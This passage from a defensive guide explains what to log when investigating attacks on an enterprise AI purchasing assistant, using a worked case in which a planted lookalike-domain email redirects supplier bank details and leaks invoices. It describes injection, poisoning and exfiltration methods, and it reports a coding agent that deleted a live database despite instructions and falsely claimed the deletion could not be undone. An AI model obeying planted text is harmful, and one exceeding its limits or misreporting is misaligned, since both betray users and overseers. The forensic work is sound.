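Narrow permissions limit what a wrong tool call can do, whatever caused it and even if nobody notices an attack. But ordinary work requires some permissions that can be misused. For example, a buyer who is allowed to send price lists to suppliers can be tricked into sending one to the wrong supplier. Permissions also tend to grow, because developers usually hear about a missing permission when a task fails but seldom hear about an unnecessary one.

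An outbound allowlist lists the destinations that the application may contact. The attacks described earlier got around such lists through forwarding services or by changing an address on the list. An attacker can also have an account on a permitted service, and the allowlist does not control which account receives the data. In October 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that code running in Claude's isolated environment could reach Anthropic's API, which the allowlist permitted, and upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

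Rovo also shows that an allowlist attached to one tool doesn't apply to the others, so the company should enforce the list on the network that all tools share. It is best to narrow the purchasing assistant's permissions first, because this also limits harm from errors. The company should then restrict the network and reserve human approval for changes that are hard to undo.

### Harmful actions without an attacker

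An agent can misuse a tool even when nobody has attacked it. Natanzi and Tang list "agency control" as a separate security objective, meaning that a model must not exceed the user's intent, its tools' privileges or the organization's policy. A model can violate this requirement through a simple error.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also reported that the deletion could not be reversed, but Lemkin restored the data. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

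A database log would have shown an authorized connection running a valid command. An attacker with the agent's credentials could have left the same entry. Investigators could not have relied on the agent's explanation either, because its statement about recovery was false.

The same ambiguity would arise if someone found that Northmoor's bank account had changed, because with the shared service account, each cause below produces the same line in the supplier database.

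| Cause | What the orchestrator's records would show |
|---|---|
| Planted message | A trace in which the new account number comes from an attacker's email |
| Model error | A trace in which the number belongs to another supplier, or appears in no recorded text |
| Stolen service account | No trace for the update |
| Genuine change | A trace in which the number comes from a real Northmoor message |

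Finding the number in an email narrows down the possible causes but doesn't prove one. Wang and colleagues call this kind of connection a candidate link, because the text may have contributed to the action but nobody has established that the text supports it. The investigator still has to verify the sender and ask Northmoor.

Before it has that answer, the company can limit the damage by suspending the update tool, stopping payments to the new account and revoking the service account's credentials. The company's incident report should initially record that the assistant's account changed Northmoor's bank details, and leave open whether an attacker was involved.

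## What to record for each prompt and each retrieval

To find out whether an attacker changed Northmoor's bank account, an investigator has to trace the tool call back to the text that led to it. That means answering four questions about the request.

| Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | User, tenant, session and trace ID |
| What did the model see? | The assembled prompt, in order |
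| Where did each piece come from? | Document, version, author and connector (the software that imports documents from a source) |
| Who else saw it? | Other requests whose prompts contained the same document or text |

Microsoft (2026) recommends a similar order in its playbook for investigating Copilot. Investigators first establish who used the assistant, when, and through which service. They then look at the resources it accessed, and finally at alerts such as a suspected injection. Microsoft's logs mainly record identity, time and resources, so they can show that the assistant read a message but not what the message contained. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, the audit log leaves out the text of prompts and responses by design, partly so that someone who steals an administrator's account can't read it there. A company that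 builds its own assistant can record the text (known as content capture) in a separate store that fewer people can open.

The logging articles of the EU's AI Act don't specify which fields to record for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew on input from 23 experts about reporting attacks on agents.

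### The prompt as the model received it

Every prompt event needs a user, a tenant, a session ID and a trace ID. The tenant is the customer organization that a request belongs to. The purchasing assistant has only one tenant, but a vendor with several customers on one index needs this field to work out which customer's data reached another. The user field is only useful if people have to sign in. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook flags agents that anyone can use without logging in, because investigators may be unable to link their activity to a named person.

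A session ID links the requests in a conversation. Microsoft advises keeping it the same across turns, since a user can lead a model toward a forbidden answer through steps that each look harmless.

The orchestrator should save the user's text before any code trims or rewrites it, and record how the text arrived. In SearchLeak, the attacker's instructions came from a link that filled in the question. A field with the value "link" would have distinguished them from text the employee typed.

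The log of each request needs to include the system prompt's version, because a change to the prompt can cause behavior that looks like an attack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a May 2025 case in which a modification to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. With the version logged, an investigator can check whether the odd answers began with the change.

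Storing the whole system prompt with each of 150,000 daily model calls would waste space. *The Agent Flight Recorder* (tianpan.co) recommends storing the text once and recording only its hash with each call. The hash should cover the finished text, after the software has filled in any variables. If those variables include the user's name and today's date, every user produces a new hash every day. In that case, storing the template once and recording the inserted values with each call takes less space.

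The most important part of the event is an ordered list of everything in the prompt, with the origin of each part. Microsoft also recommends recording a trust classification, and the purchasing assistant can use its scale from 0 (reviewed developers) to 3 (anyone in the world). *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) also logs the character positions of each chunk within the prompt, and its method for tracing a bad answer to its source depends on these exact strings and positions.

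The full text of Northmoor's message first appears in the prompt for the second model call. If the orchestrator recorded only the first prompt, an investigator would miss any instruction in the message that was outside the retrieved chunk. The events for the second and third calls can refer to the first event and list only what the orchestrator added or removed.

The record should show the text that the orchestrator removed as well as the text it added. Suppose the orchestrator shortens each chunk to 500 tokens to save money, and this cuts the last sentence of Engineering's message, which approves the G3 gasket. The model then receives Halden's false data sheet and an engineering message without the approval. An investigator who doesn't know about the cut would conclude that the model had received the right answer and failed to use it. The same applies to earlier turns that the orchestrator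 drops or replaces with a summary. The record should include the summary's text, because that is what the model received.

The orchestrator should record a filter's verdict for each part of the prompt it checks. With a single flag for the whole prompt, an investigator couldn't tell which of the six chunks triggered it. The audit record that Microsoft documents for Copilot has one injection flag for each resource and a separate jailbreak flag for each user prompt. The orchestrator should record passes too, since a missing entry could mean either that the filter found nothing or that it never ran. It should also record the filter's version and score. If version 3.2 let a planted message through with a score of 0.31, the security team can find other messages that the same version checked and run them through the updated filter.

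*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that the companies deploying a system may not be able to monitor everything in its context window. When a provider runs the model, the provider's servers also convert the messages into tokens, so the orchestrator can record the request it sent but not the tokens the model received.

### The search behind the prompt

The search engine receives a rewritten version of Dana's question, such as "Northmoor Valves order 4471 new delivery date". The orchestrator has to save this version because it determined the ranking. If one question leads to several searches, each search needs its own event.

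Recording the versions of the index and the embedding model helps investigators rule out causes other than an attack. LlamaIndex, which makes retrieval software, lists two faults that can resemble corpus poisoning. In one, the system embeds queries with a different model from the one it used for the documents, so the similarity scores mean little. In the other, the index holds outdated copies of a document alongside the current one, and the results contradict each other. Investigators can recognize both faults from the version fields. The event should also include the search settings and the reranker's version, since changing either can reorder the results.

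The record of each search should include the permission filter the search applied and the time the index last copied the permissions. If Dana searches after losing access to the 1,200 contracts but before the index updates, investigators can compare the search event with the document system's log and see that the filter was out of date. If the record held only her current permissions, they could mistake the search for a break-in, or miss the problem if she had since regained access.

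The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging both allowed and blocked access. The orchestrator can do this if it checks permissions for each result with the source system, because it receives every refusal. If the index filters by permission before ranking, it may never score the forbidden chunks, in which case there are no refusals to log.

### Retrieved chunks and prompt-used chunks

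Cui and Liu write $H$ for the ranked list that a search returns and $H_U$ for the chunks that the application inserted in the prompt, with

$$H_U\subseteq H$$

For Dana's request, $H$ has 20 chunks and $H_U$ has six. Applications often lose this distinction by accident. tianpan.co's *Data Lineage for AI Systems* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the code keeps the text of the results but discards their IDs, scores and source data, then merges, deduplicates and shortens the text before passing it to the model.

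If the company logs only $H$, it overestimates how many people were affected. A planted message might appear in the results of 200 requests but enter the prompt in only 60. The investigator would have to examine all 200 for a leak, and the company might notify people whose data was never at risk. Cui and Liu's software can make a similar error when a log omits the number of chunks in the prompt, because it then assumes ten. For the purchasing assistant, it would wrongly include four chunks that the model never received.

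If the company logs only $H_U$, the chunks used in the prompt, it can't see what the planted text displaced. If planted documents pushed a correct one down to seventh, it would look as if the company had no correct document on the subject. The full list of retrieved chunks also gives early warning, because a suspicious message that keeps ranking between seventh and twentieth could enter a prompt as soon as someone words a question slightly differently.

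An orchestrator may also merge neighboring chunks. These share 400 tokens, so joining two and removing the repeated text produces a 1,200-token passage that matches neither stored chunk. The prompt event should record the joined text and both chunk IDs.

### When an identifier no longer leads to the text

An investigator can use a logged document ID to look up a document, but its contents may have changed, or it may have been deleted, since the system retrieved it. Suppose a buyer orders the H7 gasket because of Halden's false data sheet, and Halden then uploads a corrected sheet under the same ID. An investigator who looks up the ID will find only the corrected sheet. If Halden deletes the sheet instead, the investigator will find no document at all.

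A version number shows whether the document has changed since the request, as long as the source system assigns a new number to each change. A content hash doesn't depend on the source system, because changing even one character gives a different hash. But investigators can't recover the old text from a hash, so the company has to keep the text itself, either in a document system that preserves old versions or in its own store, with one copy for each hash.

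A chunk number can come to refer to different text even if nobody edits the document. With chunks of 800 tokens and an overlap of 400, the third chunk covers tokens 801 to 1,600. If the company later switches to chunks of 400 tokens with an overlap of 200, the third chunk covers tokens 401 to 800. The two passages share no tokens, so an old log entry that refers to chunk 3 now points to the wrong passage.

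The Isle of Man centre suggests storing a hash with metadata when full prompts are too sensitive to keep. An investigator can then confirm that a prompt matches a text they already have, but can't read an unknown prompt. A hash search finds only exact copies. The 19 chunks of a RAG-sprayed email all have different hashes, so an investigator would need to search for their shared message ID to find everyone who received them.

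### What happened when the document entered the index

The indexing job may process a planted message days or months before anyone asks about its subject. The job's event shares no trace ID with Dana's request, so investigators have to link the two by document ID, version and text hash.

The event should record who created or changed the document, when, through which connector, and who may read it. For mail, it should include the full sender address and the result of the mail server's check on the sending domain. A display name such as "Northmoor Valves" doesn't prove who sent the mail, and a lookalike domain can pass the check because the attacker owns it. For a portal upload, the event should include the supplier's account. The job should also write an event when it removes a document, so that an investigator knows the period in which searches could have returned it.

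The model reads the text the parser extracted, which can differ from what a person sees. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for instructions planted in web content, covers hidden text, off-screen text and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Its software also reads the text layer of PDFs and the title and description inside SVG images. Dana could open such a document, see nothing unusual and tell the investigator it was fine.

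The event should therefore record the parser's version, the extracted text, and how much of that text a reader wouldn't see. One way to measure this is to render the page as an image, run text recognition on it, and compare the result with the extracted text. Recognition errors cause small differences, so a long missing passage deserves more attention than scattered missing characters. Hidden text isn't proof of an attack, since marketing emails often hide a preview line and web pages include descriptions for screen readers. If the job strips hidden text as a defense, it should save what it removed so that evidence of an attempted attack isn't lost.

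The record should also include the boundaries of each chunk, because they can split planted text, as *Confundo* (2026) shows. An investigator reading the original document would see the whole attack, but the model may have received only part of it.

Cleaning up too quickly can destroy all this evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends making forensic copies before containment and preserving the state of the vector database. For the purchasing assistant, the security team should block the planted message from search results and copy its index entries before deleting it.

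### A sample record

The record below covers the first model call in Dana's request. A planted email about Northmoor's bank details is at the top of the search results. To save space, the record shows only two of the six chunks used in the prompt and three of the 20 search results, with shortened IDs and hashes. The store holds the full text under each hash.

```json
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e",
  "session_id": "s-5502",
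  "time": "2026-11-03T09:14:07Z",
  "tenant": "manufacturer-01",
  "user": {"id": "dana", "login": "password+security-key"},
  "prompt": {
    "model_call": 1,
    "user_text": "Has Northmoor Valves confirmed the new delivery date for order 4471? If so, enter it in their supplier record.",
    "entered_via": "typed",
    "system_prompt_version": 41,
    "parts": [
      {"origin": "system_prompt", "start": 0, "end": 4800, "trust": 0, "text_hash": "a90c"},
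      {"origin": "tool_descriptions", "start": 4800, "end": 11480, "trust": 0, "text_hash": "5d17"},
      {"origin": "mail-88214#1", "start": 11480, "end": 14680, "trust": 3, "text_hash": "c7f3"},
      {"origin": "mail-87960#1", "start": 14680, "end": 17880, "trust": 3, "text_hash": "19be"},
      {"origin": "user_text", "start": 30680, "end": 30790, "trust": 3, "text_hash": "60d8"}
    ],
    "left_out": [{"origin": "turn-1", "tokens": 350, "reason": "history_limit"}],
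    "filters": [
      {"name": "injection-check", "version": "3.2", "part": "mail-88214#1",
       "score": 0.31, "threshold": 0.80, "verdict": "pass"}
    ],
    "prompt_hash": "e4b2"
  },
  "retrieval": {
    "query": "Northmoor Valves order 4471 new delivery date",
    "index_version": "2026-11-03.1",
    "embedding_model": "embed-4",
    "search": {"returned": 20, "inserted": 6, "reranker": "rr-2"},
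    "permission_filter": {"groups": ["buyers", "mailbox-dana"],
                          "copied_at": "2026-11-03T00:00:00Z"},
    "results": [
      {"rank": 1, "chunk": "mail-88214#1", "doc_version": 1, "text_hash": "c7f3",
       "score": 0.84, "in_prompt": true},
      {"rank": 2, "chunk": "mail-87960#1", "doc_version": 1, "text_hash": "19be",
       "score": 0.79, "in_prompt": true},
      {"rank": 7, "chunk": "doc-3051#4", "doc_version": 2, "text_hash": "b06d",
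       "score": 0.58, "in_prompt": false, "reason": "limit_of_six"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The planted email's ID leads to this indexing event, written four days earlier:

```json
{
  "action": "add",
  "document": "mail-88214",
  "doc_version": 1,
  "time": "2026-10-30T16:02:40Z",
  "connector": "mail",
  "author": "accounts@northmoor-valve.example",
  "sender_check": "pass",
  "readers": ["mailbox-dana"],
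  "parser": "html-parser 5.1",
  "chunking": {"size": 800, "overlap": 400},
  "hidden_characters": 412,
  "chunks": [{"id": "mail-88214#1", "start": 0, "end": 3200, "text_hash": "c7f3"}]
}
```

Northmoor's real address ends in "northmoor-valves.example", with an "s". The email came from a lookalike domain, contained 412 characters that Dana couldn't see, and passed the injection filter. The record stops before the model's output, so it doesn't yet prove that the email caused the bank change.

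The table marks each field as part of a minimum set, which is enough to answer the four questions, or a fuller set, which helps explain why the search and filters behaved as they did.

| Fields | Threat class | Lost without them | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| `trace_id`, `time` | All | The link between the steps of a request | Minimum |
| `session_id` | Direct injection; memory poisoning | Manipulation spread over several turns | Minimum |
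| `tenant`, `user.id` | Stolen credentials; retrieval beyond permissions | Whose account asked, and for which organization | Minimum |
| `user.login` | Stolen credentials | How the person signed in | Fuller |
| `user_text` | Direct injection | Whether the instruction came from the user's question | Minimum |
| `entered_via` | Direct injection; memory poisoning | The difference between a typed question and a prefilled link | Fuller |
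| `system_prompt_version` | Tool misuse | Whether the company's own change altered the behavior | Minimum |
| `model_call`, `parts` (origin, order, hash), `prompt_hash`, with stored text | Indirect prompt injection; compromised components | What the model read, including changed tool descriptions | Minimum |
| `start`, `end`, `trust` in `parts` | Indirect prompt injection | The exact position of a passage, and a quick search for outside text | Fuller |
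| `left_out` | Corpus poisoning | Whether the model ever saw the correct text | Fuller |
| `filters` | Direct and indirect injection | Whether a filter ran, and which other texts it may have missed | Fuller |
| `query`, `index_version`, `embedding_model`, `search` | Corpus poisoning | Why the search returned this text | Fuller |
| `permission_filter` | Retrieval beyond permissions | What the user could search at that moment | Minimum |
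| `chunk`, `doc_version`, `text_hash`, `in_prompt` | Corpus poisoning; indirect prompt injection | Which requests used the text, even after someone edits it | Minimum |
| `rank`, `score`, `reason` | Corpus poisoning | What the planted text displaced | Fuller |
| Indexing: `action`, `document`, `doc_version`, `time`, `connector`, `author` | Corpus poisoning; indirect prompt injection | The entry point | Minimum |
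| Indexing: `readers` | Retrieval beyond permissions | Who could find the document when it entered the index | Minimum |
| Indexing: `chunks` | Corpus poisoning | The link from a chunk to its place in the document | Minimum |
| Indexing: `sender_check`, `parser`, `chunking`, `hidden_characters` | Indirect prompt injection; corpus poisoning | Forged senders, and text that people can't see | Fuller |

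A company that starts with the minimum set should add `left_out` and `filters` first, because both record decisions that the orchestrator can't always reproduce later. The search settings can wait if the company archives each release of its configuration.

Someone judging an existing system can test it by indexing a harmless document, asking a question that retrieves it, then editing and finally deleting it. A colleague with only the logs and the stored text then tries to rebuild the prompt. If the rebuilt prompt's hash equals `prompt_hash`, the record is exact. Otherwise, the list of parts shows where to look for the missing text.

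## What to record for each model call and tool call

The sample record for Dana's request shows that a planted email reached the model, but it ends before the model's response. To connect the email to the changed bank account, an investigator also needs that response, the tool calls the orchestrator ran, and the changes those calls made in other systems.

### Which model answered

Each model event needs the provider, the model identifier in the request and the identifier in the response. The two can differ because some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a different model at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions behind the alias `chat-latest` on October 7 and November 24. If Dana's request on November 3 had used that alias, an investigator who repeated it in December would be testing a different model.

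You can't tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the latest dated version of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` always refers to the same version. It is safest to request fixed versions and still log the model identifier returned in the response.

A model's output can change even under a fixed identifier. Anthropic keeps a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) constant under one identifier, but updates to its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can slightly change the model's behavior. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without renaming them. If the purchasing assistant misread a scanned delivery note on September 24 and reads it correctly today, the cause may be that fix. The investigator can find the fix by comparing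 the time of the call with the provider's changelog.

An orchestrator that logs only the requested model can record the wrong one, because a different model may have answered. Several Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and customers can have the API pass declined requests to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response then names the model that answered and lists every attempt. For about an hour afterwards, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. Those responses contain no marker for a switch, because no model declined them.

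The event should also include the settings the orchestrator sent, such as the output limit, the reasoning effort and the temperature, which controls how much outputs vary. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so the log should distinguish "not supported" from a missing value. In OpenAI's API, developers can change the reasoning effort during a conversation, but the response still shows the original setting, so the orchestrator has to log the change itself.

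Each model event should record the tool definitions, because they can change during a session. Since October 30, OpenAI's Agents API has let applications replace the tool list of a running session, and new functions and MCP servers take effect at the next model call. According to tianpan.co, even a new optional parameter can change an agent's behavior. As with system prompts, the orchestrator can store each set of definitions once and log its hash in each event.

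Two request identifiers link the event to the provider's records. OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends logging the identifier that the API returns. Customers can also send their own, which must be unique for each request. Several model calls can share Dana's trace ID, so adding the call number makes each identifier unique, as in `7c1e-2`. If the connection fails before a response arrives, OpenAI's support team can use the customer's identifier to check whether the request reached them.

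Customers of a hosted model can't record its weights, the provider's exact software version or the internal scores of the provider's safety classifiers. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't return the probabilities of its output tokens. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can record all of these, but has to maintain the model and its safeguards itself.

### Outputs, refusals and retries

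The orchestrator should save the whole response, including any text alongside a tool call, before a filter changes it. It should also save the stop reason, which the provider returns to show why the output ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven, including `tool_use`, which means the application has to run a tool, and `max_tokens`, which means the output reached its length limit. If the output reaches that limit in the middle of a tool call, the log should include the incomplete call and show that the orchestrator didn't run it.

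A refusal from a Claude model arrives with HTTP status 200, so a monitor that counts HTTP errors won't detect it. The response often gives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". The category can be a clue to planted text, since Anthropic says that the safety checks in its Claude apps also cover files, memory and content from connectors. If Dana's question about a delivery date produced a "cyber" refusal, an investigator should look at the six chunks in the prompt. An attacker could also block answers by planting a document that triggers a refusal whenever it enters a prompt. Counting refusals by document ID would help find such a document.

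When a model refuses partway through an answer and a second model takes over, the API omits the first model's partial text if the orchestrator doesn't stream responses. The list of attempts still includes that text's token count, so an investigator can tell that the text existed but can't read it. The main token count covers only the attempt that produced the answer, so a cost investigation needs the counts for every attempt.

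For each failed call, the log needs the error code as well as the status. OpenAI returns `slow_down` when a customer's traffic rises too quickly and `server_is_overloaded` when its model is temporarily overloaded. A series of `slow_down` errors could come from a runaway tool loop or a stolen key.

Each retry needs its own entry. Suppose the mail service accepts a message but its confirmation never reaches the orchestrator, which then sends the message again, so Northmoor receives two emails. If the log combines both attempts into one entry, the investigator will look for only one email.

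### The tool call as requested and as executed

The arguments in the model's output can differ from those the orchestrator uses, so tianpan.co recommends recording both. For example, the model might ask to attach "open invoices", and the orchestrator then looks up a report with that name. If the log has only the requested arguments, an investigator can't tell which file left the company. The executed arguments identify the file but don't show whether the model or a faulty lookup chose it. tianpan.co also recommends recording every call that writes, sends, pays or deletes, even if the company records only a sample of other calls.

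The event for a tool call should identify the tool, the server that provides it and the server's version, because two MCP servers can both offer a tool named `send_mail`. It should also include a hash of the tool's description, so that investigators can check which version of the description the model read. The log should record the ID and permissions of the token used for the call, the user, and the application acting for that user. It should never contain the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could then use it.

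A policy decision is hard to check later without the data it was based on. After the attack on Northmoor's contact address, for example, an entry that recorded only "allowed" would look normal. If the entry also included the trace ID of the last change to that address, the investigator could go directly from the email to the earlier attack. The orchestrator should log denied calls too, because they can reveal an attack that failed.

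When a person approves a tool call, the log needs to include the text they saw on the screen. A copy of the tool's arguments isn't enough, because the screen may have shortened or hidden some of them. It's also useful to log how long the person took to respond, because someone who approved a long email after two seconds probably didn't read it all.

Since October 30, OpenAI has let eligible projects use a model instead of a person to approve or deny tool requests, based on the conversation's intent and the risk. The log should therefore identify the type of approver and, for a model, record its version and input. Text planted in that input could influence the approving model as well.

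The orchestrator should save the tool's full result, since the result becomes part of the next prompt. The orchestrator should also record side effects separately, such as a new file or a copy in the Sent folder, because the result may show only that the call succeeded.

### Finding the same action in another system's log

The orchestrator's record shows the request it sent to another system. To find out what that system did, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both systems' logs.

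| System | Identifier to save | What the other log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Message ID from the email's header | All recipients, including hidden copies, and delivery status |
| Supplier database | Transaction ID | Old and new values, and any further changes the database made automatically |
| Network proxy | Trace ID in a request header | The full address and the amount of data sent |
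| Model provider | Both request identifiers | Whether and when the request arrived |

Some mail services replace the message ID that an application proposes, so the orchestrator should save the final ID. It can also put the trace ID in a comment on the database command, provided the database logs full commands.

Network logs need more preparation because most web traffic is encrypted. An ordinary firewall can usually record which site the application contacted but not the rest of the address, where stolen data would be. A proxy, a server that relays the application's outgoing traffic, can log the full address if the company lets it decrypt the traffic. The proxy should remove the trace ID before forwarding the request to an outside site.

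These identifiers also let an investigator trace an entry in another system's log back to the request. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain of records, so a company has to test its own chain. For example, an employee can start with one line of the mail server's log and try to find the question that led to the email.

### The sample record, continued

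In Dana's request, the first model call led the orchestrator to change Northmoor's bank account. The next record covers the second model call, which produced an email to the attacker. Under the mail policy in this example, the user must approve any recipient who isn't in the supplier records.

```json
{
  "trace_id": "7c1e",
  "model": {
    "model_call": 2,
    "time": "2026-11-03T09:14:13Z",
    "provider": "example-ai",
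    "requested_model": "model-a",
    "returned_model": "model-a-2026-09-15",
    "client_request_id": "7c1e-2",
    "provider_request_id": "req-90d4",
    "settings": {"max_output_tokens": 4000, "effort": "medium",
                 "temperature": "not_supported"},
    "tools_hash": "5d17",
    "output": [
      {"type": "tool_call", "id": "call-31", "name": "send_mail",
       "arguments": {"to": "accounts@northmoor-valve.example",
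                     "subject": "Bank details updated",
                     "body_hash": "d3c8",
                     "attach": "open invoices"}}
    ],
    "stop_reason": "tool_use",
    "tokens": {"input": 7910, "output": 214},
    "attempt": 1,
    "error": null
  },
  "tool": {
    "call_id": "call-31",
    "time": "2026-11-03T09:14:22Z",
    "name": "send_mail",
    "server": {"id": "mail-server", "version": "2.8.1"},
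    "description_hash": "0c52",
    "executed": {"to": ["accounts@northmoor-valve.example"],
                 "subject": "Bank details updated",
                 "body_hash": "d3c8",
                 "attachments": [{"document": "report-771", "doc_version": 1,
                                  "text_hash": "f21a"}]},
    "credential": {"token_id": "tok-58", "user": "dana",
                   "actor": "assistant", "scope": "mail.send"},
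    "policy": {"rule": "new-recipient", "version": 12,
               "in_supplier_records": false, "decision": "ask_user"},
    "approval": {"by": "dana", "type": "person",
                 "shown_at": "2026-11-03T09:14:17Z",
                 "answered_at": "2026-11-03T09:14:20Z",
                 "screen_text": "Send mail to Northmoor Valves? Subject: Bank details updated",
                 "answer": "approve"},
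    "result": {"status": "accepted", "attempt": 1, "text_hash": "77ab"},
    "side_effects": ["message_sent", "copy_in_sent_folder"],
    "target_id": "<b81f@manufacturer.example>"
  }
}
```

The target ID leads to this line in the mail server's log:

```
09:14:22 message-id=<b81f@manufacturer.example> sender=dana rcpt=accounts@northmoor-valve.example bytes=48211 status=delivered
```

Dana approved the email after three seconds. The screen showed the name "Northmoor Valves" instead of the address and didn't list the attachment. The attacker now has a list of open invoices and knows that the bank details have changed. The recipient's address matches the sender of the planted email, which is strong evidence that the model took the address from that email.

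The table continues the minimum and fuller sets from the prompt and retrieval record.

| Fields | Lost without them | Set |
|---|---|---|
| `provider`, `requested_model`, `returned_model` | Which model produced the output | Minimum |
| `output` with stored text, `stop_reason` | What the model requested, and whether the output was complete | Minimum |
| `client_request_id`, `provider_request_id` | The link to the provider's records | Minimum |
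| `tools_hash`, `description_hash`, with stored text | Which tool descriptions the model read | Minimum |
| `settings` | Conditions for repeating the call | Fuller |
| `tokens`, `attempt`, `error` | The source of a high bill, and repeated actions | Minimum |
| `call_id`, `name`, `server`, `executed` | What the orchestrator ran | Minimum |
| `credential` | Whose permissions allowed the action | Minimum |
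| `policy` | Which rule allowed or stopped it, and why | Minimum |
| `approval` | What the approver knew | Minimum where approval exists |
| `result`, `target_id` | The outcome, and the matching entry in the other system | Minimum |
| `side_effects` | Changes that the result doesn't mention | Fuller |

### Memory entries, links and images

An assistant that saves memories should log every write, change and deletion, with the old and new text and the session and trace in which it happened. Each prompt event should list the memories in the prompt and their versions. An investigator can then trace a false memory back to the session that created it and forward to every request that used it, but can't tell from these records whether a memory was true. The purchasing assistant should log the same information for each field in its supplier records.

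For each answer, the application should save the text it displayed, every link and image address, and what it did with each address. It should also log clicks on links. Images are harder to track because the browser requests them without going through the orchestrator. A browser can report images that the page's content security policy blocks, but not images from permitted sites, so these reports would not have revealed EchoLeak. Loading all images through the company's own server would put every image address in one log. The purchasing assistant doesn't load outside images, so it can raise an alert whenever the model outputs an image address.

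### Changes to prompts, permissions, connectors and filters

A change to the application can cause an incident days later without appearing in any request trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording such changes in one chronological log, together with the decisions that authorized them. It treats prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned assets, so that each change has a time and a responsible person.

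One of their examples is a bank's assistant that recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which model version, prompt and settings were in use, and who approved them. Companies often have this information scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads.

In the proposed log, a `ServingConfigChanged` event records a change to the running application, and `GuardrailTriggered` records a filter's intervention. An `Approval` event states who authorized something, why and within what limits. A `RiskWaiver` records a temporary or limited exception to a standard control. All events share a core set of fields, which this example uses:

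```json
{
  "event_id": "cfg-118",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-29T15:20:00Z",
  "system": "purchasing-assistant",
  "actor": "priya",
  "event_type": "ServingConfigChanged",
  "deployment_id": "production",
  "details": {"setting": "injection-check.threshold",
              "old": 0.30, "new": 0.80,
              "reason": "too many false alarms",
              "waiver": "cfg-117"},
  "prev_hash": "4be0",
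  "curr_hash": "a6f9"
}
```

Priya changed the filter's threshold one day before the planted email arrived. The filter scored that email 0.31, so it passed under the new threshold of 0.80 but would have failed under the old one of 0.30. The waiver, `cfg-117`, records who accepted the risk and when the exception should have ended.

The order of events alone wouldn't establish this. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". The filter's recorded score provides the missing evidence here. If the email had scored 0.12, it would have passed under both settings, and the change would have made no difference.

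To protect privacy, the proposal recommends logging metadata instead of raw text where possible, and letting an event link to a fuller log with stricter access controls.

The paper includes a small Python library to show that the idea is practical, but it doesn't test whether the library helps real investigators. The library can log only the changes that people or software report to it, so it misses a threshold that someone edits directly on a server. A company can catch such edits by regularly comparing a hash of the running configuration with a hash of the last recorded version. The company also needs change events from the systems that manage permissions and connectors, since the orchestrator may not control either.

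### What recorded reasoning can show

Many current models produce reasoning text before they answer or call a tool. Customers have only limited access to this text when they use hosted models, so they may not be able to use it to learn why the assistant sent an email.

| Source | Raw reasoning | What the customer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models through Anthropic's API | No | A summary, and an encrypted copy that only Anthropic can read |
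| OpenAI's hosted models | No | A summary on request, and the number of reasoning tokens |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models | Yes | The full text |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the reasoning summary is written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. Anthropic's current models return an empty reasoning field by default, so a company that never changed this setting may have saved thousands of blank entries. OpenAI provides summaries only if the developer asks for them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that the full reasoning text is available from its open-weight models but not from its hosted ones.

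Adding a "reasoning" field to every tool call to get around these limits can trigger a refusal on several Claude models, because the classifiers treat the field as an attempt to extract internal reasoning. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result.

Reasoning from earlier calls can also be part of the model's next input. On GPT-6.2 models, if the orchestrator edits an earlier tool result, the API removes the reasoning that came after it. Deleting personal data from old results could therefore change the model's later behavior. The API lists these removals in the response's `input_transformations` field, which the model event should include.

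Summaries help investigators decide which traces to read first. Suppose 200 requests included a planted message, and each full trace takes ten minutes to read. Reading them all would take about 33 hours. If 12 summaries mention changing bank details, an investigator can start with those traces and finish them in two hours.

The other 188 requests still need checking, because a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, and current ones may do better or worse.

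Suppose an investigator thinks there is a probability $p$ that the planted message caused an action. If the reasoning mentions a real cause with probability $m$, and never mentions the message when it wasn't the cause, then the probability after finding no mention is

$$P(\text{cause}\mid\text{no mention})=\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)}$$

With $p=50\%$ and $m=25\%$, the result is 43%. Finding no mention of the message has barely changed the estimate.

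Even if the model mentions the planted email, it might have changed the bank account because of another document. An attacker can also try to shape the model's explanation, for example by planting text that tells it to describe the change as Dana's request. EchoLeak's instruction never to refer to the email had a similar purpose.

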